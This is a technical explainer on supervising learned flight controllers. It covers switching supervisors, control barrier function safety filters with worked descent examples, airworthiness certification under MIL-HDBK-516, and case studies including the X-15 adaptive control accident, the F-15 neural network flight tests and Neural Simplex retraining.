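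A longer hold reduces chatter but takes more time from the mission. Waiting for a person's approval also affects what the backup controller must be able to do. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which carry out an emergency manoeuvre and then give up control, from reversionary controllers, which can complete the remaining tasks at lower performance. If an uncrewed aircraft needs an operator's approval to switch back from its backup controller but has lost its radio link, it might have to rely on that controller for the rest of the flight, and one that can only pull up would not be able to do this.

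Dunlap and colleagues propose several levels of response, so that a brief problem does not end the mission. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is an unlatched supervisor that corrects it when necessary. If Plan B is not enough, develops a fault or behaves in a way an operator wants to investigate, Plan C hands the machine to a latched backup controller. Plan D acts immediately to prevent total loss. For a spacecraft, this could be a safe mode that points the solar panels at the Sun.

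### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter corrects the desired command instead of discarding it, so it needs a rule for how large the correction must be. The usual rule uses the safety margin *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter chooses the command *u* nearest to the desired one that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. Far from the boundary *h* is large, so the rule allows the margin to shrink quickly. As *h* gets smaller, the permitted rate falls, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. At worst the margin decays as *e*^(−α*t*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If at least one available command satisfies the rule at every state in the safe set, *h* is called a control barrier function.

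In the descent example, let *u* be the net upward acceleration, and leave out the delay and the buffer. The margin is then the height minus the pull-up distance, *h* = *z* − *v*²/2*a*. The height falls at rate *v*, and the pull-up reduces *v* at rate *u*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + *vu*/*a*

Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − α*h*/*v*)

Suppose the margin is 50 metres and α is 1 per second. With *v* = 100 and *a* = 40, the aircraft must pull up at at least 20 m/s². If the learned component commands 25, the filter passes that on unchanged, but if it commands 5, the filter raises it to 20.

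The next table applies the formula to an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second from several heights. Each row is a separate case.

| Height (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Minimum pull-up, α = 1 (m/s²) | Minimum pull-up, α = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 175 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 150 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| 135 | 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 125 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

On the same assumptions, a switching supervisor would do nothing until 125 metres and then command the full 40 m/s². If the learned component commands a constant-speed descent, the filter with α = 1 starts to intervene just below 225 metres. Doubling α makes the filter intervene 50 metres lower, but more abruptly. If the learned component keeps commanding a descent, the aircraft gradually levels off towards the minimum height, and the filter does not force it to climb away.

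The choice of *h* matters as much as the choice of α. If engineers used height alone as the margin, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain *u*. The filter could not satisfy the rule by changing the command, because an acceleration takes time to affect the speed. Subtracting the pull-up distance from the height solves this. The aircraft would also lose the entire 50-metre margin during a half-second reaction delay without a pull-up, so a practical filter has to calculate *h* for the state it expects half a second ahead.

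#### Several commands and several limits

An aircraft usually has more than one command to adjust, such as roll rate and pull-up. For most aircraft models, each safety limit then takes the form *c*·*u* + *d* ≥ 0, where *u* is the list of commands and *c* and *d* depend on the current state. If the desired command *u*₀ breaks one limit and the actuators have capacity to spare, the nearest permitted command is

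*u* = *u*₀ − *c*(*c*·*u*₀ + *d*)/|*c*|²

When the filter enforces several limits, it must first determine which of them restrict the command. Three limits have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. The filter can either try the combinations and apply a formula or use a numerical solver. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) compares the computing times of the two methods. The formula suits problems with many commands and few limits. The solver suits problems with few commands and many limits, such as an aircraft filter that adjusts only two commands but enforces a long list of limits. The same limits often restrict the command from one moment to the next, so the filter can save time by trying the previous combination first.

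#### Blending as a simpler alternative

The F-16 project avoided this optimisation. Its filter calculates

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*₀ + λ*u*_b

where *u*_b is the backup command and λ = *e*^(−β*h*), with β a constant that sets how early the blending starts. At the boundary λ is 1 and the backup has full control, while far inside the safe set λ is almost zero. In the descent example, with β set at 0.02 per metre and a margin of 50 metres, λ would be 0.37. A desired pull-up of zero and a backup pull-up of 40 m/s² would blend to about 15 m/s².

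The blend is quick to compute, but it can change a command more than necessary. λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the desired command, so near the boundary the filter also alters commands that were already safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits in flight, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed up and down. The filter also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. A steeper blending function would have reduced the oscillation but left the pilot with less control near the limit, and the engineers gave priority to the pilot's control.

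### Which method works best?

Dunlap and colleagues tested four combinations of these methods on the same task. A small spacecraft approached another from almost 10 kilometres away, under a speed limit that tightened as the distance shrank. The approaching spacecraft's primary controller ignored the limit. All four supervisors kept the spacecraft safe, but their computing times differed widely. The times below are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest method. The last column draws on Hobbs and colleagues' account of what each method requires.

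| Method | Intervention | Relative computing time | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, safe set computed in advance | Abrupt | 1 | A large safe set and a backup controller |
| Filter, safe set computed in advance | Gradual | 3.25 | A large safe set |
| Switching, recovery simulated in flight | Abrupt | 11.31 | A backup controller and a small set of safe end states |
| Filter, recovery simulated in flight | Gradual | 13.33 | The same, with a backup controller whose commands vary smoothly |

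Most of the extra time comes from simulating the recovery. Once a supervisor does that, replacing switching with a filter adds only 18% to the computing time. The gap could be wider for an aircraft, because this kind of filter must also calculate how a slight change in the starting state would shift the whole recovery path. For a model with eight variables, that means tracking 64 additional quantities along the path, which is one reason the F-16 project chose blending. The simulated recoveries also lasted only five seconds, and longer ones would take more time to compute.

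Dunlap and colleagues recommend computing a safe set in advance wherever engineers can define one, and using switching when processing power is limited. They prefer filters for operational use when the computer can run them, because filters interfere less with the primary controller and are better at handling several limits at once.

Whether a filter interferes less than a switching supervisor depends on the mission. The filter makes smaller corrections but starts making them earlier. If an aircraft has to fly very low to avoid radar, a filter that resists every descent could hinder it more than a supervisor that waits until the last moment and then takes full control. Engineers can raise α to make the filter act later, but it then behaves more like a switching supervisor.

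#### When the model is wrong

Every method relies on a model of the machine. Suppose the aircraft in the descent example can accelerate upward at only 30 m/s², perhaps because of damage, instead of the 40 m/s² its designers assumed. It then needs 167 metres to stop its descent instead of 125, and will hit the ground even if the supervisor acts at the full trigger height of 215 metres. The 30-metre buffer covers a shortfall in acceleration of about 19% at this speed, but less than 6% at 200 m/s.

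A fixed buffer is therefore a poor defence against this kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more systematic approach: engineers set bounds on the possible disturbance and require the command to be safe for every disturbance within those bounds. In the example, they could assume that the aircraft will achieve only 32 m/s². This would add 31 metres to the trigger height at 100 metres a second and 125 metres at 200, so the protection would grow with speed. However, it would also shrink the safe set and make the supervisor intervene earlier in ordinary flight.

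Acting early also helps. Without a delay or buffer, a switching supervisor that starts at 125 metres and gets only 30 m/s² will be 42 metres short. A filter with α = 1 has already slowed the aircraft by that height and would be only about one metre short, according to a numerical solution of the equations. The filter does better only because it starts earlier. A switching supervisor that took over at 225 metres would have more than enough room.

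Small errors in the model can let a system exceed its limits even when nothing has broken. The F-16 filter kept its commands within g-force limits, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded those limits by fractions of a g. The model had treated the controls' response as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated.

#### When no command is permitted

A filter may have no available command that satisfies its rule. If a gust pushes the aircraft in the example 10 metres outside the safe set, the formula requires a pull-up of 44 m/s², which is more than the aircraft can produce. Two limits can also conflict, even if each is reasonable on its own. With a margin of 10 metres, the ground limit requires at least 36 m/s², but a separate limit to protect the airframe might allow no more than 30 m/s².

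Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution. In the first case, the best response is probably the strongest pull-up available, which may still use up only part of the buffer. The second case is better solved in the design, by calculating the safe set with both limits applied. The supervisor would then start the recovery early enough for a 30 m/s² pull-up to work. Switching doesn't remove the problem, because although a switching supervisor always has a command to send, that command may not work outside the safe set either.

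### Fitting a filter to military airworthiness rules

Even a supervisor that works must satisfy the authorities that decide whether an aircraft may fly. In the United States, military authorities draw on the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C), which lists criteria, standards and methods of compliance for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The handbook is guidance only, so nobody can cite it as a requirement. Each service's airworthiness authority uses it to define the requirements for a particular aircraft.

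*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural-network controller with a safety filter could meet these criteria. The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. The usual argument is that the aircraft is safe because the controller and the vehicle each have certain properties. With a filter, engineers need to prove less about the controller and the vehicle, provided that they also prove what the filter does.

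The study's design consists of the neural network, the filter, a component that sets the operating mode of both, and a recorder. All except the recorder are safety-critical. The researchers reviewed the criteria in sections 14 and 15 that concern autonomous control and found the handbook's own methods of compliance good enough for all but two.

Criterion 14.3.3 asks engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. Completely verifying the neural network is impractical, so Rowanhill and colleagues rely on the filter to rule out dangerous commands. This only partly satisfies the criterion, because the filter prevents only the hazards its limits cover. For example, a filter that enforces a minimum altitude and a geofence does not prevent the aircraft from running out of fuel.

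Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. One of those functions is to keep the aircraft within its safety limits. Here too, the filter can provide proof where the neural network cannot. The study lists no limitations on this use of the argument.

For both criteria, the researchers wrote an assurance argument, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Their main claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the neural network produces an unsafe command. For this to be true, every command must pass through the filter, and the filter must release only commands that satisfy the limits. The filter must also finish its calculation in time and be able to satisfy all the limits at once.

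The main argument is a step-by-step proof. If the aircraft is in the safe set now, the filter can find a command that keeps it there until the next check, when the same reasoning applies again. The descent formula has this property because the required pull-up never exceeds *a* while *h* is zero or more. If *a* is too optimistic, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the aircraft can't pull up as hard as the proof requires. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the models rather than the filter's mathematics.

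The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Eleven are proofs, equations or other mathematical analyses, and others include simulation results, expert reviews and checks that the simulations are valid. Engineers must document how quickly the controls respond, justify the limits they assume for disturbances such as wind, and show how the filter behaves in unusual conditions. With a filter, engineers do not have to verify the neural network completely, but they still have considerable work to do.

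Rowanhill and colleagues did not put an aircraft through certification. They also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour. They propose a plausible way to meet two difficult criteria, but an airworthiness authority would still have to accept it.

The Department published a new version of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on May 29, 2026, according to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). The new version separates the checks that engineers must complete before flight testing from those they need before operational use. This could suit a learned component with a supervisor, which might first fly within tight limits while engineers gather the remaining evidence.

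In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace predicted that existing contracts would stay with the C version of the handbook and new ones would use the D version. It also expected the D version to drop most requirements about engineers' working methods and concentrate on measurable results. The technical reasoning in the 2023 study does not depend on the handbook's wording, but a new programme would have to match its claims and evidence to the revised criteria. Dayton Aerospace advised companies to begin with sections 4, 14 and 16, of which the study covered only section 14.

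## When should a supervisor override a classical controller?

A conventional autopilot is often among the best-tested software on an autonomous aircraft, but a supervisor may still have good reason to override it. Sometimes the autopilot correctly follows dangerous instructions. At other times the instructions are sound, but a learned component predicts that a change would help the autopilot carry them out better. Engineers can call both interventions overrides, but they need different evidence to justify them.

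### Two meanings of override

Suppose a planner tells an autopilot to hold an altitude of 300 metres when a 400-metre ridge lies ahead. An autopilot that follows this instruction correctly will fly the aircraft into the ridge. To prevent this, a supervisor only has to establish that the aircraft is about to leave the safe set and order a climb, so it doesn't have to fly better than the autopilot. The autopilot can often fly the climb itself, because the fault is in the instruction it received.

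In the other case, a learned supervisor adjusts a sound autopilot to improve performance, such as by following a route more closely. This reverses the Simplex arrangement, because the component that engineers understand less corrects the one they understand better. Engineers therefore need evidence to justify letting the learned component make the change.

Uncertainty should make a safety supervisor quicker to override the autopilot and a learned supervisor slower to do so. A safety supervisor with only a rough estimate of the ridge's height should climb earlier, because an unnecessary climb does little harm and missing a necessary one would destroy the aircraft. When it is unclear whether a learned supervisor's correction will help, the supervisor should leave the autopilot alone, because the aircraft is safe without the correction. A system with both kinds of override therefore needs a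 separate decision rule for each. The safety check also has to run last, so that it covers commands the learned supervisor has changed.

### Grounds for correcting a sound autopilot

A learned supervisor is most useful when the aircraft has left the conditions its autopilot was designed for. Engineers tune many autopilots by gain scheduling, which stores different controller settings for different speeds or other operating points. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, point out that these settings depend on the operating point, not on the combination of wind and manoeuvre. The autopilot can therefore adapt only slightly when a strong crosswind coincides with a tight turn.

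Damage to the vehicle can also justify an override, because it can invalidate the model that a conventional controller relies on, as Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia explains in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2026).

The learned supervisor may also predict that the aircraft will break a limit. If it is a safety limit, the safety supervisor should step in even if the learned supervisor does not, but it may use an emergency manoeuvre that interrupts the mission. A learned supervisor that predicts the problem 30 seconds ahead could avoid this interruption with a gentle turn.

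None of these grounds is enough by itself to justify an override. Training is least likely to have covered unusual weather and damage, so the learned component's predictions may become less reliable in the same conditions where the autopilot needs correction.

### A benefit that survives its own uncertainty

Suppose a learned supervisor predicts that a small change of heading would bring the aircraft 15 metres closer to its route. If this figure is uncertain by 20 metres, the true effect could be anything from a 35-metre improvement to a 5-metre deterioration, and the supervisor should not override. If it is uncertain by 10 metres, even the bad end of the range is a 5-metre improvement, and an override is justified. The rule is to act only when

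predicted improvement − uncertainty > 0

where the uncertainty is half the width of a range that contains the true value, say, 95% of the time.

The decision to override should depend on the uncertainty of the predicted improvement rather than that of each prediction. Suppose the supervisor predicts a route error of 40 metres without the correction and 25 metres with it, each uncertain by 14 metres. If the two prediction errors are independent, the 15-metre improvement is uncertain by √(14² + 14²), or about 20 metres. But both predictions probably depend on the same estimate of the wind. An error in that estimate shifts both in the same direction, so much of it cancels in the difference, which could reduce the uncertainty to 10 metres.

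The rule gives up some benefit, because an improvement of 15 ± 20 metres is still a gain on average, but it guards against overestimated gains. A supervisor usually picks the correction that looks best out of several, and that is often the one whose benefit it has overestimated most. Suppose it compares six corrections that have no effect, and its prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a 95% interval of ±10 metres. At least one correction will look better than doing nothing 98% of the time. If the supervisor acts only on predicted gains above 10 metres, it will override needlessly 14% of the time.

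### A learned supervisor above the autopilot

In their June 2026 study, Iscan and Temiz placed a learned supervisor between the mission plan and a classical autopilot on a simulated fixed-wing drone. The plan supplies a target airspeed, altitude and heading. At each step, the supervisor can leave these targets alone or change one of them, moving airspeed by 2 metres a second, altitude by 10 metres or heading by 3 degrees in either direction. The software then limits the target airspeed to between 20 and 140 metres a second and the target altitude to between 0 and 450 metres. The autopilot flies to the adjusted targets, and the supervisor never moves the control surfaces or the throttle directly.

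#### How it chooses a correction

The supervisor does nothing in calm flight. It activates when any of several measurements crosses a threshold, such as an airspeed error of 10 metres a second, an altitude error of 35 metres or a wind of 8 metres a second. It then shortlists corrections that suit the problem.

One score for each correction comes from Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each kind of situation. After every step, the software updates the entry for situation *s* and action *a*:

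*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.12 [*r* + 0.95 max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, which falls with tracking errors and heavy loads, and the next term is the best score available in the new situation *s*′.

A second score comes from a critic, a function that estimates how bad a situation is likely to become. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation defines this value exactly, but solving it for an aircraft with 12 state variables is impractical, so the study approximates the value with a simple formula and a coarse grid of 1,296 situations. A hand-written predictor estimates the situation one step after each correction, and the critic compares it with the situation after doing nothing.

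A risk filter then removes some candidates. It blocks heading changes when the aircraft is more than 10 metres off its path in strong wind and turbulence. It also checks whether a correction would sharply raise the predicted cost, make an already slow aircraft climb in rough air, or add to a high structural load. But a correction that fails these last checks can still pass if the critic rates it at least as good as doing nothing, so a wrong prediction can bypass much of the filter. Doing nothing always remains available as the fallback, and the supervisor picks the option with the highest combined score.

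The software bypasses both the critic and the filter in some severe conditions, such as when the aircraft is more than 25 metres off its path in strong wind and turbulence. The stated reason is that the hand-written predictor is least reliable there. The software then uses the Q-learning table to choose, but that table is also learned. Under the uncertainty rule, an unreliable prediction would be a reason to leave the autopilot's targets unchanged.

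The scores don't account for uncertainty either. They include a small penalty for making any change, but the penalty is the same however uncertain the benefit. Iscan and Temiz attribute their supervisor's advantage in the hardest cases to comparing each candidate with doing nothing. But subtracting the same do-nothing score from every candidate's score cannot change how the candidates rank, so any better choices must come from something else, such as the critic's predictions or the filter.

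#### What the simulations found

The researchers compared the full supervisor with the autopilot alone and with a simpler supervisor that used only the Q-learning table. Each flew the same 20 missions once, and each mission lasted 45 to 60 seconds. The missions included orbits, take-offs, climbs and "fight" missions with fast S-turns, mostly in steady winds of about 10 metres a second with added gusts. The simulated drone weighs 1.56 kilograms, but its motor setting and nominal speed of 140 metres a second are stress-test values, not those of a real aircraft.

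| Measure | Autopilot alone | Q-learning table only | Full supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error (m) | 339 | 89 | 45 |
| Median path error (m) | 171 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean altitude error (m) | 114 | 66 | 65 |
| Mean airspeed error (m/s) | 10.5 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Time beyond load or actuator limits | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.33% |

The full supervisor reduced the mean path error by 87% compared with the autopilot alone, but the airspeed error rose in every mission. In four missions, the supervisor also followed the path less accurately than the autopilot. In the worst of these, a long straight leg in a crosswind, the path error rose from 85 to 156 metres.

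Two fight missions account for 42 metres of the full supervisor's 44-metre advantage in average error over the simpler one. In both, the simpler supervisor did worse than the autopilot alone, while the full supervisor cut the autopilot's error from 421 to 57 metres in one and from 559 to 215 in the other. However, the share of time spent beyond load or actuator limits rose from 0.4% to 1.5% in the first and from 0.5% to 5% in the second. That share fell to zero in the other two fight missions.

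Shorter tests gave a different ranking. In 1,000 eight-second runs with each controller, the autopilot alone stayed closest to the path, with a mean error of 0.9 metres against 1.2 for the full supervisor. It also did best in a separate 60-second fight run, with 177 metres against 189.

The altitude and airspeed errors are relative to the adjusted targets, not the original plan. A supervisor can therefore reduce them by moving the targets towards the aircraft's current altitude and airspeed, without bringing the aircraft closer to the plan. The path error does not have this problem.

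A more serious weakness is that both supervised versions included a conventional program that the autopilot alone lacked. This program adjusts the throttle, pitch command and elevator whenever a correction is active or the disturbance is strong, so the supervised system acts on the actuators even though its learned part never does so directly. In one climb into a headwind, both supervisors reduced the path error from 644 metres to 0.65. Because they choose corrections in different ways, such similar results suggest that most of the improvement came from something they share, perhaps this program. Iscan and Temiz acknowledge that they did not test the parts separately. An obvious next experiment would be to add the program to the autopilot alone.

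The Q-learning tables also kept updating during the test missions, so the results do not show how a finished supervisor would handle new missions. The study includes no flight tests or proof of safety. The full supervisor was changing a target 89% of the time, partly because 18 of the 20 missions had enough steady wind to activate it. A supervisor that intervenes this often is part of normal control, so engineers would need evidence that it works throughout a flight, not just in rare emergencies.

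### Learned controllers in the inner loop

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have let learned controllers directly move the elevator, ailerons and rudder in simulations of a Cessna Citation business jet. Their hybrid design starts with a neural network that they train in simulation and then freeze. Small added layers keep adjusting in flight, using a simple model of the aircraft's response that the software updates from recent measurements.

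*Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024) tested the design after the elevator lost 70% of its effectiveness. The average tracking error was 2.5% of the target's range with adjustment in flight and 8% with the frozen network alone. With no fault, adjustment reduced the error only from 2.8% to 2%. It also made the aircraft oscillate more. At the standard setting, only 36 of 50 initial training runs for the adjustable layers succeeded, but all 50 succeeded with smaller random starting values.

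Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tested several versions of the design on a wider range of faults. The table gives the average tracking errors for the main version in the thesis.

| Condition | Frozen network | With adjustment in flight |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Elevator movement limited to ±2.5° | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Rudder stuck at −15° | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| Horizontal tail 30% less effective | 12.0% | 4.1% |
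| Icing | 8.9% | 2.9% |

Adjustment helped most when the control surfaces could still compensate for the problem. When the tail lost effectiveness, the controller moved the elevator further and restored nearly normal tracking. No version could correct the sideslip caused by the stuck rudder. In icing, the aircraft slowly lost speed and height because the controller did not control the engines.

Another version handled the stuck rudder best, with an error of 24.7%. According to the thesis, its more aggressive behaviour may have given it more freedom to adapt to that fault. But when the elevator lost 90% of its effectiveness, the same version drove the control surfaces to their limits and lost control of the aircraft. A developer who tested only the stuck rudder might have chosen a version that could not handle the elevator fault.

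The main version also uses uncertainty during training. It rates an action by *Q* + μσ, where *Q* is the expected reward and σ is the spread of possible rewards. The thesis uses a positive μ, which favours uncertain actions, whereas the override rule penalises them. Favouring them can help a network explore in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but a supervisor deciding whether to override a working autopilot needs a negative μ. The spread is also learned from training, so it may stay small for a fault that training never included.

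### Bounded correction or full authority?

Limiting the size of each correction does not limit the accumulated effect. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second on a heading that is wrong by 3 degrees drifts 94 metres sideways in a minute. The permitted altitudes in the June 2026 study start at zero, so they would not prevent an order to descend to the ground. Bounded correction therefore still needs a separate safety supervisor. The main advantage of bounded correction is that the autopilot keeps stabilising the aircraft, and the system can drop the learned correction at any moment and continue under conventional control.

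The Delft design has a weaker fallback. Teirlinck and van Kampen propose returning the aircraft to the frozen network and restarting the learning if the adjustments go wrong. But in the later stuck-rudder tests, the frozen networks had average errors of 67% to 300%. Teirlinck and van Kampen also recommend more research on safety across the aircraft's full range of speeds and altitudes before any flight tests.

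Bounded correction works only if the autopilot can still stabilise the aircraft. If damage has made the control loop unstable, moving the target altitude by 10 metres will not fix it. Commanding the control surfaces directly might, but the evidence does not yet show that a learned controller would do this better than a classical one. The June 2026 study did not simulate damage, and the two Delft studies compared learned controllers only with one another.

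For an undamaged aircraft in rough weather, bounded correction looks like the better choice, because engineers can inspect each change and reverse it at once. Full authority is easier to justify when the autopilot is already losing control. The override rule compares a correction with what would happen without it, so if the aircraft would otherwise crash, even a very uncertain improvement may be worth trying. But it is hard to tell reliably when an autopilot is losing control. A faulty sensor can make a working autopilot appear to be failing, and giving a learned controller full authority then could cause the loss of control that engineers hoped to prevent.

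## What may the system learn while it is in service?

Iscan and Temiz's supervisor and the Delft controllers kept changing their own parameters during simulated flights. This online learning can help a machine cope with damage or weather its designers did not foresee, but it also means the component flying the aircraft at the end of a mission may differ from the one engineers tested.

How much this matters depends on what changes, so the table separates four cases. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error.

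| Kind of change | What changes | Do earlier test results still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a plan in flight | Waypoints and tasks | Yes, if the tests covered the range of permitted plans |
| Adapting gains in flight | A few numbers in a fixed control law | Only if engineers tested the whole range of gains |
| Retraining a network in flight | Thousands of parameters | Only to the version before the change |
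| Retraining between missions | The same parameters, in a new version | No, but engineers can test the new version before it flies |

### Three gains on the X-15

A system can be unsafe even if it has few adjustable numbers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies only one aerospace accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That vehicle's adaptive system adjusted just three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw.

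The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached a height of 108 kilometres. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in such thin air but quickly became more effective as it descended. As a rough rule, a control loop is stable only while the controller's gain multiplied by the surfaces' effectiveness stays below a limit, so if the surfaces become ten times as effective, the highest stable gain falls to a tenth.

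NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the control system on one of the three X-15s set its gains without measuring the air. The system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, then kept the oscillation below a set size. The aircraft made 65 flights with this system. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft, but it damped unwanted motion better during re-entry. It also compensated for physical changes, including a half-inch coating on one side of the tail.

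The method relied on detecting one small oscillation, and other effects could imitate or hide it. Pilot inputs, turbulence and electrical noise sometimes made the system lower the gain when the pilot needed it. Looseness in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high. Very large commands also hid it by saturating the electronics, and the gain then rose past the stable limit. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch and roll shared the same control surfaces and pitch was using all their movement. Each gain had a maximum, but it had to be high enough for thin air, which made it far too high for dense air.

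On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to about 80 kilometres. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a scientific experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Eight seconds after the disturbance ended, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Within seven seconds, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

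Barshi and colleagues conclude that this oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. But the electrical fault came first, and they judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when clear signs of trouble appeared. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because it did not count as flight-critical. Adams should also have disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, but he apparently forgot.

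Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky offered a different explanation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and found that the adaptive system could not compensate. A modern adaptive controller recovered in the same simulation. However, they had no flight recordings, and their simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, whereas the real one did. Barshi and colleagues, who had telemetry from the flight, give the more convincing account. It implies that the last safeguard against the adaptive system was a switch that a very busy pilot had to remember to use.

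### Limits on the F-15's neural networks

In 2006, NASA flew an adaptive system that could disengage automatically. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes a heavily modified F-15 with a conventional controller and three small neural networks, one for each axis, that added corrections. Changing the networks' weights had much the same effect as changing the controller's gains. When the aircraft's response differed from the intended one by more than a threshold, the software changed the weights until the error was small again, without having to identify what had failed.

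The networks were experimental software running on a single computer, so a safety monitor limited their commands. The engineers used the speed of a command to distinguish faults from legitimate corrections, because both could be large. A jammed tail surface, for example, might need a large correction. Commands could change freely inside a window that gradually re-centred on the current command, so a large correction could build up slowly. A command that changed quickly reached the edge of the window, and the monitor slowed it down. If the command stayed at the edge, the monitor eventually disengaged the research system. It disengaged the system immediately if a command went outside fixed outer limits.

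Compensating for a failure can also put the control surfaces in unusual combinations of positions that overload parts of the structure. NASA tried to run a model of the structural loads on board as another monitor, but it needed too much memory, and Bomben and colleagues say it would also have been too inaccurate. The pilots kept to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit, although loads on the ailerons occasionally reached 84%.

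Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while the software held one half of the horizontal tail still. They rated the handling from 1 to 10, where lower is better. In one version of the failure, the networks improved the first pilot's rating for precise flying from 3 to 2. The second pilot gave a 3 without the networks, but a 4 for pitch and a 7 for roll with them, because the pilot's corrections set off a rolling oscillation.

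Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the problem mainly to one weight in the pitch network. It reduced the unwanted effect of roll commands on pitch but distorted the roll response. Their modelling suggested that a weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion, but that weight hardly changed. Engineers had set the error thresholds for adaptation at 120% of the errors in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, to stop the networks from adapting constantly to small errors. The roll errors in formation flight stayed below that level, even during the oscillation. A lower threshold would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive.

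The pilots were also adapting. Without the networks, the first pilot rated one failure 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying, then 3 for both on a later flight. Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs, so the flights provide little evidence of how the monitor would have handled a real fault in a network.

### Retraining behind a supervisor

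The X-15 and F-15 systems adjusted controllers whose structure engineers already understood. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, went further by retraining an entire neural controller during operation. They built on the Simplex architecture, whose original version kept the trusted controller in charge until a person re-enabled the new software. Their version works in four steps:

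1. The neural controller proposes an action, and the supervisor predicts the state one time step later. An action is unrecoverable if it would take the machine to a state from which the backup controller might not be able to keep it safe.
2. If the action is unrecoverable, the backup controller takes over. The action never reaches the machine, but the software stores it as a training example with a large penalty.
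3. While the backup controller is in charge, the neural controller keeps proposing actions. The software simulates the result of each one, scores it and updates the network.
4. The neural controller regains control when the supervisor does not expect to intervene again soon. The supervisor can check this by simulating the retrained controller for several steps, or by waiting until the machine is far enough from danger.

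In one experiment, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, it needed 0.2 metres to stop. The supervisor added a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a sensor allowance of 0.01 metres, so when the rover was at top speed, the supervisor took control if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returned control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

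The supervisor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network without a supervisor, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
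| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 retraining updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover actually encountered. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the results do not show how well a retrained network would handle a new area.

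The researchers also retrained a deliberately under-trained controller for a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The supervisor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

The penalty for rejected actions was essential. In a separate test on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and using only the replacement as a training example. Those networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with the penalty did so in none. Similarly, if a flight recorder keeps only the commands that the supervisor released, retraining data taken from it will leave out the mistakes that the network most needs to avoid.

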